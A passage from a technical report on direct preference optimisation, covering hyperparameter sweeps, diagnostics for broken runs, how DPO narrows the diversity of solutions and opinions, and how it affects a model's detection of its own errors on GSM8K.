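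The most useful result for a team with little compute is that early checkpoints predict the final ranking fairly well. After 600 updates, about 30% of the run, the ranking over all benchmarks had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B. For the 4B model, the leader at that point also finished first. These checkpoints came from full-length runs, before the learning rate had decayed much, so the result may not apply to short runs with a compressed schedule.

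Mahadik and colleagues also simulated automated search methods, using values interpolated from their runs. With enough computation for roughly 16 full runs, a method that predicts performance from completed trials consistently beat random search, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on the chat score. No method did better than random search when there was only enough computation for two full runs.

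Each combination had just one training run, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. The 0-to-1 scale also doesn't show how large the differences are, because the worst combination gets a 1 even if all of them score almost the same. The 4B model's Elo scores spanned 295 points, which suggests that the differences were large for that model, at least in chat.

### Signs that a run has gone wrong

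The first check is that the standard loss starts at 0.693 on a single batch, whatever the value of β. An adapter run should start there too, because adapters are usually initialised to contribute nothing. A different value usually means that the policy and the reference model had different weights or received different inputs. For example, the code may have loaded the wrong reference checkpoint or stored reference log-probabilities computed with another prompt template.

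Nikazad and Ramanujan report a training loss that falls from about 7 to near zero. At β = 0.1, a loss of 7 means that the policy starts with a gap of about 70 nats in the wrong direction, which shouldn't be possible before training. This may be a harmless effect of logging. Their code accumulates gradients over 16 small batches, and if it logged the sum of the losses instead of the average, the first value would be about 11 and could soon fall to 7. But a fault in the reference log-probabilities would also produce a high starting loss, so their results on error detection are uncertain too (see the section on checking for errors).

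A normal starting loss doesn't guarantee a good run. Liu and colleagues found that DPO on Instella-MoE converged but left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. The same recipe caused no such drop on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a small network called a router sends each token to 6 of 64 specialised subnetworks, or experts. Pretraining keeps tokens evenly spread across the experts by adjusting a bias for each expert after every step and adding a small penalty for imbalance to the loss.

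Liu and colleagues suspected that these mechanisms, configured for much higher learning rates, were too strong for DPO. The bias moved at 1 × 10⁻³ per step, while the DPO learning rate peaked at 8 × 10⁻⁸. They compared routing after two DPO runs with routing in the SFT model. With load balancing on, the router's top-ranked expert had changed for 54% of tokens, and about three or four of the six selected experts were the same as in the SFT model. With both mechanisms off, the top-ranked expert had changed for 5% of tokens, and the sets of six were nearly identical.

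DPO raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7 with load balancing off. The score on the code benchmark LiveCodeBench rose by 4.7 points, but the IFEval score fell by 4.4. Liu and colleagues turned off both mechanisms together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. For other mixture-of-experts models, measuring how often the router's choices change during DPO is a quick way to check for the same problem.

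When a dense model's accuracy falls below that of its SFT checkpoint, the more likely cause is unsuitable preference pairs or a learning rate that is too high. Logging the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately helps diagnose the problem, because the loss alone doesn't reveal whether both responses are losing probability.

Training code truncates any example longer than a set maximum, which is easy to miss. Mahadik and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens for prompt and response together on Dolci and 2,048 on UltraFeedback, and cut off the ends of longer responses. This may do little harm to chat data, but a reasoning trace cut at 4,096 tokens can lose its final answer. If the rejected solution goes wrong only after the cut, DPO lowers the probability of correct reasoning and never trains on the mistake. Prignano and colleagues avoided this by training with a context of 65,536 tokens, which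 was long enough for every pair. A team without the memory for that can drop the pairs that don't fit, though it will then lose many of the hardest problems.

A length limit can also distort the evaluation. Prignano and colleagues tested Limite before and after DPO with context limits of about 65,000 and 131,000 tokens:

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, shorter limit | Change in accuracy, longer limit | Change in response length |
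|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +3.4 | +7.7 | +28% |
| AIME 2026 | +1.9 | +9.5 | +35% |
| HMMT February 2025 | +5.7 | +9.4 | +22% |
| HMMT February 2026 | −2.3 | +7.7 | +19% |
| Apex Shortlist | −1.5 | +9.2 | +19% |
| BeyondAIME | −4.9 | +6.6 | +26% |
| ArXivMath, May 2026 | −4.7 | +4.2 | +59% |

DPO appears to hurt accuracy on four of the seven benchmarks with the shorter limit, but it helps on all seven, by 4 to 9 points, with the longer one. The two sets of tests also differed in how many requests the server handled at once, but the obvious explanation is that DPO's longer responses more often reached the shorter limit before giving an answer. Reporting the share of truncated responses next to accuracy would show whether this happened. The gains also require at least 19% more tokens per answer.

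### A sweep for a small team

For one model of about 8 billion parameters and 60,000 preference pairs, the training for a reasonable hyperparameter search takes about a day and a half on four H100s. Mahadik and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs at that size split the model across four H100s and averaged 19 GPU-hours each.

Most settings can stay fixed: the summed loss, 128 pairs per update, one epoch, and a linear schedule with 10% warm-up. The maximum length should fit nearly all the pairs. Before starting, the team should confirm on one batch that the loss is 0.693 and measure the SFT checkpoint on every benchmark it plans to use.

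The search itself covers nine combinations:

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | run 1 | run 2 | run 3 |
| Learning rate 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | run 4 | run 5 | run 6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | run 7 | run 8 | run 9 |

This grid includes the common default of β = 0.1 and the lower values that did best on Dolci. For length-normalised DPO, the team can multiply each β by the median response length, which gives 5, 15 and 50 for 500-token responses. For adapters, a sensible middle learning rate is 1 × 10⁻⁵, the value from Nikazad and Ramanujan.

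1. Train all nine to 30% of the run, using the schedule for the full length, and save the optimiser's state so that training can resume.

2. Score each checkpoint on several hundred problems of the kind the final test will contain, but not from that test. With 500 problems and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about two points, which is too large to pick a single winner reliably.

3. Finish the best three. If the winner is at the edge of the grid, try the next value beyond it, such as β = 0.003.

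4. Repeat the winning combination with two more random seeds, and report the average of the three runs with their spread.

If the grid isn't extended, the search takes the equivalent of 6.8 full runs, or about 130 GPU-hours of training. At the $1.75 per GPU-hour that Tice and colleagues assumed, it would cost about $230, plus evaluation. With a dataset the size of Dolci, where the 8B runs averaged 105 GPU-hours, the same search would cost about $1,250.

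The team should keep all three finished models, even if their accuracy is nearly equal. Some may have moved much further from the SFT checkpoint than others, and the team can't tell from single-answer accuracy whether one model has lost more of its ways of solving problems or become worse at detecting its own errors.

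## Diversity of reasoning: what DPO rewards and how to measure the effect

The DPO loss has no term for variety, so it doesn't reward a model for solving a problem in more than one way. In the ideal case, though, DPO leaves the model's existing balance between equally good solutions unchanged.

### Equal rewards keep the old ratio

Because the best policy π* weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, any two responses y₁ and y₂ satisfy

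π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = ( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) × exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β ).

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio doesn't change.

We can treat each way of answering the car-park problem as a single response. Suppose the reference model uses algebra half the time, swaps motorcycles for cars 10% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the other 40% of the time. The reward for a correct answer multiplies its probability by e³, or about 20, before rescaling.

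| | Algebra | Swapping | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Before rescaling | 10.04 | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| Best policy | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

At the ideal optimum, algebra is still five times as common as swapping, but both have gained probability from the wrong answers. The chance that eight samples include at least one swapping solution therefore rises from 57% to 76%.

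This holds only if the two rewards are exactly equal. A program that checks only the final answer gives both routes the same reward, but a human or model judge may slightly prefer one. If judges prefer algebra 52.5% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the ratio then grows from 5 to 1 to about 14 to 1. At β = 0.01, which did best in Mahadik and colleagues' hyperparameter experiments, it grows to about 110,000 to 1.

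### Why training narrows the output anyway

Each preference pair has only one chosen response. If a team samples solutions from the model and picks a correct one for each pair, it will pick algebra about five times as often as swapping, because the model writes algebra that much more often. These frequencies make no difference at the ideal optimum, but with one label per pair the optimal gap is infinite, so the gap that training reaches depends partly on how often each kind of pair appears.

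A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Each of the three responses has its own adjustable score, and plain gradient descent updates the scores using five pairs with algebra preferred over the wrong answer for every pair with swapping preferred over it. By the time algebra's implicit reward is 2 above the wrong answer's, swapping's is only about 1.35 above it. At β = 0.1, that difference of 0.65 equals 6.5 nats, which raises the ratio of algebra to swapping from 5:1 to roughly 3,500:1. The effect is probably smaller in a real network, because raising one response's probability can also raise that of similar responses, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

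DPO also suppresses valid routes when they end up on the rejected side of a pair. When a team labels pairs by model size, every correct solution from the smaller model counts as rejected. A judge who likes equations may also reject the swapping solution even though it is right.

Other routes appear in no pair. In the three-response example from Yin and colleagues, the loss was zero for almost any split of probability between the chosen response and the unlabeled one. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in training agents, which are models that act over many steps. Training on pairs of a successful and a failed attempt teaches the model to tell success from failure, but doesn't specify how to divide probability among several successful attempts.

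Finally, offline DPO doesn't sample new solutions during training, so if the data contains no swapping solutions, DPO can't reward them. GRPO would sample at least one swapping solution in 57% of its groups of eight and could reward it. But it would also sample and reward algebra five times as often as swapping, so sampling during training makes it possible to reward rare approaches but doesn't ensure that the model keeps using them.

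### Diversity at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety is lost at each stage of training. They used 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose developers released the model after every stage. One checkpoint is the base model, and the other twelve belong to three lines:

- **Think** (three checkpoints) writes a reasoning trace before its answer. Its SFT data has about 2.3 million traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning follow.
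- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT and repeats all three stages with other data. Its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, and its DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for maths, code, instruction following or a general mix.

The 15 tasks cover summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. For most tasks, Karouzos and colleagues used about 500 prompts. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and removed any reasoning trace before measuring how much the responses differed. They used four main metrics:

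| Metric | What it compares | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | distinct words and short phrases, adjusted for length | higher means more varied wording |
| SBERT distance | embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning | 0 means the same meaning, values near 1 mean very different meanings |
| NLI diversity | whether one response implies or contradicts another, according to a classifier | 0 means they imply each other, above 1 means they contradict each other on balance |
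| Vendi score | the same embeddings as SBERT distance | the effective number of different responses, from 1 to 16 |

The Vendi score and SBERT distance use the same embeddings, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

The next table gives the change in SBERT distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
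|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining diversity | 38 | 34 |

SFT accounts for most of the loss of variety in both lines. The figure for Instruct is −38, even though that line starts from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%. The second round of SFT therefore restored some variety, probably because its data came from more sources.

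DPO's share looks larger when compared with the diversity left before it was applied. DPO removed 4 of the remaining 38 points in Think, or about a tenth, and 23 of 62 in Instruct, or more than a third. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's chosen and rejected responses were both close to what the collapsed model already wrote, which would make the gradients small. This doesn't fit well with the data, since Olmo 3's developers took the chosen responses from a stronger model and made the rejected ones as poor as possible. A simpler explanation is that Think had less diversity left to lose.

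The effect of DPO also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Instruct, DPO removed 63% of the base level of diversity on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code does, and 53% on one set of news summaries. It removed 42% on each of two sets of MATH problems, algebra and geometry. But it raised diversity by 21 points on GSM8K. In Think, it slightly raised diversity on both MATH sets and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

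Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning often changed in opposite directions. On story prompts, the EAD score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Anyone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that post-training increased diversity.

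Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing a reasoning trace causes the narrowing. They made the Think models answer directly by supplying an empty trace, and concluded that this recovers no diversity. That holds for maths, where the final Think model's SBERT distance on GSM8K was 0.051 with traces and 0.052 without, but their per-task results contradict it for summaries. On one dataset of Reddit posts, the distance rose from 0.161 with traces to 0.323 without, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating the reference summaries 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so much of the recovered variety may be poor writing.

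### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model's responses become less diverse when it stops making mistakes, which is acceptable. To separate this effect from a loss of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured SBERT distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones. If the distance between correct responses also falls, fewer errors can't fully explain the drop in diversity.

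They attribute 57–64% of the lost diversity on the maths tasks to real narrowing, along with 83% on IFEval, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. These shares are approximate. In their published averages for the final Think model, the fall in diversity among correct responses is about 70% of the fall among all responses on the maths tasks, and about 65% on MBPP.

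Those shares reflect all of post-training, so judging DPO requires comparing correct responses from just before and just after the DPO stage. The table gives this comparison for five of the six tasks.

| Task | Instruct, before → after DPO | Think, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.098 → 0.137 | 0.060 → 0.049 |
| MATH algebra | 0.110 → 0.067 | 0.051 → 0.053 |
| MATH geometry | 0.140 → 0.082 | 0.080 → 0.082 |
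| MBPP | 0.098 → 0.059 | 0.058 → 0.067 |
| IFEval | 0.171 → 0.155 | 0.180 → 0.159 |

In Instruct, correct answers to the MATH problems became about 40% more alike. The share of correct samples also fell, from 56% to 51% on algebra and from 26% to 23% on geometry. Together, these changes are the clearest evidence in the study of harmful narrowing at the DPO stage. In Think, the changes are small and go in both directions.

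For code, the result depends on the metric. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs by breaking each one into a tree of operations and measuring how many branches two programs share. By this measure, the programs became more varied after DPO in all four comparisons. In Instruct, the average structural distance rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on HumanEval and from 0.68 to 0.78 on MBPP, although text embeddings of the same programs became more alike. Neither metric directly counts algorithms. Two programs can implement the same idea with different loops, and adding error handling changes a program's structure.

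Another way to look for harm is to count the problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). If DPO removed the only approach that worked on some problems, this number should fall.

| Task | Instruct, before → after DPO | Think, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH algebra | 83.2% → 81.6% | 78.8% → 78.2% |
| MATH geometry | 61.0% → 54.9% | 59.5% → 61.6% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% → 97.0% | 95.7% → 95.1% |
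| MBPP | 54.8% → 53.6% | 53.6% → 52.8% |

The only large change was on geometry, where Instruct solved about 29 fewer of the 479 problems after DPO. The other changes were about two percentage points or less, so in most of these cases the model lost few solutions because of the narrowing.

### Diversity and majority voting

On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 samples raised the final Think model's accuracy from about 93.0% to 93.4% and the base model's from 56.0% to 80.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's smaller gain to its correct answers being nearly identical.

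Most of this contrast would exist regardless of diversity. The base model and the final Think model each produced at least one correct answer on about 95% of the questions. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so voting could hardly add more than two points, while the base model could gain nearly 40.

A fairer comparison uses two models with equal accuracy. On MATH algebra, the Think model without its reasoning trace and the RL-Zero model trained on maths were both right about 49% of the time. Voting raised accuracy by 7 points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse.

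Even this doesn't show that diverse correct reasoning caused the larger gain. Correct samples all count as votes for the same answer, whether they use algebra or swap motorcycles for cars. Suppose one model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Voting can't improve its accuracy. If a second model is right half the time on every question, and its errors are scattered over many different numbers, voting will almost always select the right answer. Neither model needs more than one valid method, so a voting gain shows only that outcomes vary between samples of the same question.

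### What the Olmo 3 results say about DPO

Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models rather than training new ones with one factor changed at a time. Each DPO stage had its own preference pairs, starting model and settings, so the 23-point drop in Instruct is their combined effect. Instruct might also have lost 23 points if its developers had run SFT on the chosen responses instead. All the models come from one family and have 7 billion parameters.

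The metrics also measure reasoning only indirectly. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that, with the traces removed, the study measures answer diversity. On GSM8K the remaining text averaged 137 words across the 13 models, so it usually contains some explanation as well as a number. But a sentence embedding represents the overall meaning of a text. Two solutions to the car-park problem mention the same vehicles, wheels and answer, so their embeddings may be close even when one uses equations and the other doesn't. A Think model could also try several routes in its trace and then write up the same one every time.

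Other training stages besides DPO can also narrow output. In Instruct, reinforcement learning reduced diversity on GSM8K by 37% of the base model's level, although DPO had raised diversity on the same task. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they answered only 50–61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Much of their variety comes with errors that SFT would have removed.

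Earlier research is also mixed. According to Karouzos and colleagues, a 2025 study of story generation by Peeperkorn and colleagues found that diversity fell most at the DPO stage. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models are more diverse than other models when only high-quality outputs are counted.

### Counting successful strategies

Ko and colleagues measured something closer to solution routes. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of text-based task: moving around and handling objects in a small grid world (BabyAI), solving puzzles in which the player can change the rules (BabaIsAI), and shopping online (WebShop). An environment runs the model's actions and reports whether the model succeeded. The researchers then used rules to group successful attempts whose action sequences differed only superficially.

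If a model makes K attempts at a task and succeeds with U distinct strategies, its coverage is U/K. A second score is 2^H/K, where H is the entropy, in bits, of how the successes are distributed across strategies. This score falls when most successes repeat the same few strategies. If eight attempts succeed and four strategies account for two each, H is 2 bits and both scores equal 4/K. If one strategy accounts for five of the eight successes and three others account for one each, U is still 4, but 2^H falls to about 2.9.

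| Model | Success rate | Distinct strategies per attempt | Entropy-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| After SFT | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

SFT nearly tripled the number of successful strategies, because the base model rarely succeeded. DPO then raised the success rate slightly but reduced that number. Since more attempts succeeded, removing errors can't explain the drop. This is more direct evidence than the embedding results for Olmo 3 that DPO reduces the number of successful strategies, though it concerns sequences of actions rather than mathematical reasoning.

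In another experiment, on BabyAI alone, Ko and colleagues shared one model across four tasks instead of training a separate adapter for each. DPO raised the success rate from 0.78 to 0.81 and the number of strategies per attempt from 0.41 to 0.43. The same loss can therefore narrow or slightly widen the range of strategies, depending on the training setup.

The narrowing also seems to have been easy to reverse. The main results use a sampling temperature of 0.6. When Ko and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for the DPO model, the number of strategies per attempt rose from 0.31 to 0.39, more than the SFT model had at 0.6. The success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, though they describe this as a trade-off. DPO had apparently concentrated probability on a few strategies without eliminating the others. The SFT model might also gain strategies at a higher temperature, so a fair comparison would raise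 the temperature for both.

### Default collapse

Preference training can also narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. Dierking and colleagues use *default collapse* to mean that a model nearly always takes one side when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular view. They distinguish this from a loss of *steerability*, the ability to adopt another view when instructed.

Their experiments used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained separate models towards each side. In the DPO runs, on GPT-4.1 mini, the favoured side's answer was the chosen response in every pair, an extreme case in which a valid alternative is always rejected.

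SFT, RLHF and DPO all made the favoured side more dominant and the other side harder to elicit. The best-documented results are for SFT on Llama-3.1:

| Share of held-out questions | Before training | After SFT towards one side |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows either side when instructed | 88% | 0.9% |
| Model recognises which answer belongs to which side | 76% | 11% |

By the end of SFT, the model chose the favoured side by default on essentially every question, including questions about work and family, which were absent from training. If reasoning generalises the same way, training a model to always prefer algebra in one area of maths could also suppress other methods elsewhere. But the questions tested here were about values and had two fixed answers, and nobody has shown that preferences for solution methods generalise like this.

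Disagreement among judges gave only limited protection. In the RLHF experiments, Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on data in which 25% or 45% of the labels favoured the minority side. With the weakest KL penalty, the trained model took the majority side on 93% of questions when 25% of the labels disagreed, and on 70% when 45% did. A model that matched the split in the labels would have done so on 75% and 55%.

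A small number of SFT updates on recognising the two sides restored the lost ability in the collapsed Llama models. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the default stayed mostly the same. The recognition prompts resemble the steering prompts, which may explain part of the recovery. Like the temperature experiment of Ko and colleagues, the result still suggests that a behaviour can disappear from a model's output while most of what produces it remains in the model.

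### Measuring the effect before and after DPO

A team can check whether DPO has removed valid solution routes by comparing correct solutions from the SFT checkpoint with correct solutions from the DPO model trained from it. Embeddings and voting gains don't show whether routes were lost. For one DPO run sampled at one temperature, the procedure below takes about 10,000 samples, and someone must group about 2,400 solutions by method. Sampling at the two higher temperatures in the last step triples both numbers.

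1. **Choose the problems.** Collect about 200 problems with checkable answers and at least two known solution routes, none of them from the training data. The SFT checkpoint should solve each one at least a third of the time, or there will be too few correct solutions to compare.

2. **Train a control.** Starting from the SFT checkpoint, run more SFT on the chosen responses alone, with the same number of updates as DPO. If this model narrows as much as the DPO model, the chosen responses are a likelier cause than the DPO loss.

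3. **Sample all three models in the same way.** Take 16 responses per problem from the SFT checkpoint, the control and the DPO model, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit. Keep the reasoning traces. Record how many responses hit the length limit, because a model that writes longer solutions may lose its slower routes to truncation.

4. **Compare equal numbers of correct solutions.** Draw four correct solutions at random from each model for each problem, and leave out problems on which any model has fewer than four. Report how many problems this removes.

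Without this step, a more accurate model appears more diverse. In the ideal car-park example, the ratio between the routes never changes, yet all the correct solutions among 16 samples together cover an average of 1.81 routes before DPO and 1.94 after it. With four correct solutions from each model, the average is 1.52 for both.

5. **Group the solutions by route.** Write down the rule first. For the car-park problem, solving for c and solving for m would count as one route, and swapping vehicles as another. Remove solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps, and replace them with other correct samples where possible. If a trace tries several routes, count the one that produces the answer and record the others separately. The people or the model doing the grouping shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote which solution. If a model does it, a person should regroup the solutions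 to at least 50 problems to check its work.

6. **Count the distinct routes among the four solutions and average over the problems.** If DPO changed the ratio in the car-park example from 5 to 1 to 50 to 1, the average would fall from 1.52 to 1.08. If the difference between two models varies across problems with a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error over 200 problems is 0.05, small enough to detect a change of that size. Repeat the DPO run with two more random seeds.

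7. **Measure answer diversity separately.** Remove the traces from the same correct solutions and calculate the SBERT distance between the final responses. If the number of routes stays the same while the distance falls, DPO has made the write-ups more uniform without making the reasoning narrower.

8. **Repeat at higher temperatures.** Sample all three models again at 1.0 and 1.3, and compare them at settings that give similar accuracy. If the DPO model recovers its routes with little loss of accuracy, changing the sampling temperature costs much less than training again. If it doesn't, compare pass@16 on the full set of problems, including those that step 4 removed. A fall in pass@16 means that the lost routes were needed to solve some of the problems. If pass@16 is stable, the model has become narrower but still solves about as many problems in 16 attempts.

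## Checking for errors: what DPO rewards and how to measure the effect

A model that can solve the car-park problem in several ways may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Self-verification can happen while the model writes a solution, or afterwards, when someone asks it whether a finished answer is right. The usual preference pairs reward checking during a solution only through its effect on the final answer, and they contain no examples of judging a finished answer.

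### What a correct-or-wrong label teaches about checking

In theory, a label on the final answer is enough to encourage checking. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 40 of every 100 solutions, tries to correct half of those mistakes, and succeeds half the time. As in the diversity example, the reward for a correct answer multiplies its probability by e³, or about 20, before rescaling.

| Kind of solution | Final answer | Before DPO | Best policy |
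|---|---|---|---|
| No slip | right | 60% | 84% |
| Slip, successful correction | right | 10% | 14% |
| Slip, failed correction | wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Slip, no correction | wrong | 20% | 1% |

Under the best policy, slips are rarer, and the model attempts a correction after 91% of them instead of 50%.

The available training pairs, however, more often favor solutions without corrections. Attempted corrections appear in 10 of the 70 right solutions (14%) and 10 of the 30 wrong ones (33%), because a solution has something to correct only if it has already gone wrong. If each pair matches a random right solution with a random wrong one, a correction appears only in the rejected solution in 29% of pairs and only in the chosen one in 10%. DPO could therefore teach the model to avoid phrases like "wait, that gives 64 wheels", even though in this example a solution that contains a mistake can reach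 the right answer only by correcting it.

To learn that checking helps, a model needs training pairs in which two continuations follow the same mistake, one that corrects it and one that doesn't. Independently sampled solutions seldom provide such pairs. Labelling the whole solution also doesn't show which step made it wrong, a weakness that *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) stresses for hard maths problems.

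The label also doesn't reward admitting an error. One wrong solution might end with "12 cars" and another with "12 cars would mean 64 wheels, so this can't be right". Both go on the rejected side, though the second is much more useful to a reader.

Offline training adds another difficulty because the pairs contain mistakes from an earlier model. Once DPO has made those mistakes rarer, the policy's remaining errors may be of other kinds, and it has no new pairs from which to learn to catch them. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* reports that Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that SFT on recorded corrections suffers from this mismatch between recorded and current errors, and that they instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Their finding concerns SFT, but offline DPO also learns from recorded text.

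### How much of the gradient reaches a check

Even when the chosen solution contains a useful check, the loss hardly depends on it. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a shift of 0.05 nats per token produced a gap of 20 nats between two 200-token responses. A 15-token check in the chosen response contributes 0.75 nats of that gap. Without those 0.75 nats, the loss would be 0.136 instead of 0.127. The pair's weight in the gradient therefore shrinks as the gap grows, whether or not the model has become more likely to check.

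Tokens with the same weight can still have gradients of very different sizes. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for one at 0.99. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A small share of the tokens had very large gradients, and these tended to be tokens to which the model gave low probabilities. Most of their analysis uses SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, but they report the same pattern for DPO.

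If a model rarely checks its work, the first word of a check is improbable and gets a large push, which weakens the objection that a short check has little effect among the other tokens. The push raises the word's probability in a preferred solution and lowers it in a rejected one. Confident mistakes are harder to remove because probable words get a smaller push. If the model writes a wrong step with a probability of 0.95, the push against it is 0.05, a tenth of what it would be at 0.5.

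What DPO rewards also depends on how the two responses in a pair differ. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared token gradients in GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, "positive" or "negative". The gradients of identical words were very similar, while those of the two differing words pointed in opposing directions. DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, so the gradients of shared words largely cancel and those of differing words reinforce each other. If two solutions were identical except for a final check, most of the training signal would therefore fall on the check. Pairs this similar also risk likelihood displacement, so a team using them should track the chosen response's probability.

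A recent theoretical result seems to suggest that error checks late in a response get little training signal. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues argue that SFT and DPO mainly change the first few tokens of a response. They assume that, after some position, the model gives each next token in the training data a probability above 1 − ε. If so, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those later positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is an upper bound on how strongly the parameters affect the token scores. With ε = 0.01, the gradient bound is 0.14C. They also prove that, with a small enough learning rate, the model's predictions at these positions stay close to the original model's throughout training.

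The assumption is reasonable for refusals, because a response that opens with "Sorry, I cannot" has a fairly predictable continuation, but it is still only approximate. Lyu and colleagues found that next-token probabilities in two Llama models rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which is too loose to rule out large gradients. Their training experiments also used SFT, so only the proof supports the claim about DPO.

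The argument does not apply to the decision to start a check. After "so there are 12 cars", a model can stop or write "Check:". If it seldom checks, "Check:" is improbable and the argument's assumption fails there. The argument applies better to the text that follows. Once the model has written "12 × 4 =", the next number is nearly certain and gets little gradient, which does no harm if the arithmetic is right. Late position alone is therefore a poor reason to expect DPO to ignore checks. If DPO does ignore them, a more likely cause is a shortage of pairs in which the chosen response checks and the rejected one doesn't.

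### Solution pairs and verdict pairs on GSM8K

Nikazad and Ramanujan directly tested whether DPO changes a model's ability to detect its own errors. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt 2,000 GSM8K problems up to five times each, then verify its answers. They built two sets of preference pairs from the results and trained a separate model on each.

In the solution pairs, the chosen response is a correct solution and the rejected one is wrong. In the verdict pairs, the prompt contains a problem and a candidate answer, and each response is a written verification ending in PASS or FAIL. The chosen response has the right verdict. Each run had about 119 updates of 16 pairs, or roughly 1,900 pairs in total.

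At test time, each model solved a problem and then judged its own answer. The *acknowledgement rate* is the share of a model's wrong answers that it marks FAIL. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of its right answers that it marks FAIL. The paper reports percentages, but readers can calculate the counts from its sample sizes.

| | Before DPO | After solution pairs | After verdict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
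| Problems tested | 350 | 350 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Acknowledgement rate | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| False-alarm rate | 13.4% (39 of 291) | 10.2% (31 of 303) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |
| Unflagged errors per 100 problems | 5.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 |

Training on solution pairs produced fewer wrong answers overall, but more that the model did not flag. Training on verdict pairs, which should have taught the model to recognise errors, also lowered the acknowledgement rate by more than 20 points.

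The accuracy gain from solution pairs is 3.4 points before rounding, with a standard error of 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The small fall in false alarms after solution pairs and the rise in unflagged errors could also easily be due to chance. The acknowledgement rate fell by 23 and 21 points, with standard errors of 9 and 10, so these falls are probably real, though their size is very uncertain. The clearest change is the fall in false alarms after verdict pairs, which is 9 points with a standard error of 2.4.

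The acknowledgement rate alone doesn't measure how well a model tells right from wrong. A model that always answers FAIL acknowledges every error. Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to flag with the measure

d′ = z(acknowledgement rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the model before DPO, z(0.678) is 0.46 and z(0.134) is −1.11, so d′ is 1.57. A model that flags right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

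| | Share of all answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 22.6% | 1.57 |
| After solution pairs | 14.9% | 1.14 |
| After verdict pairs | 11.2% | 1.62 |

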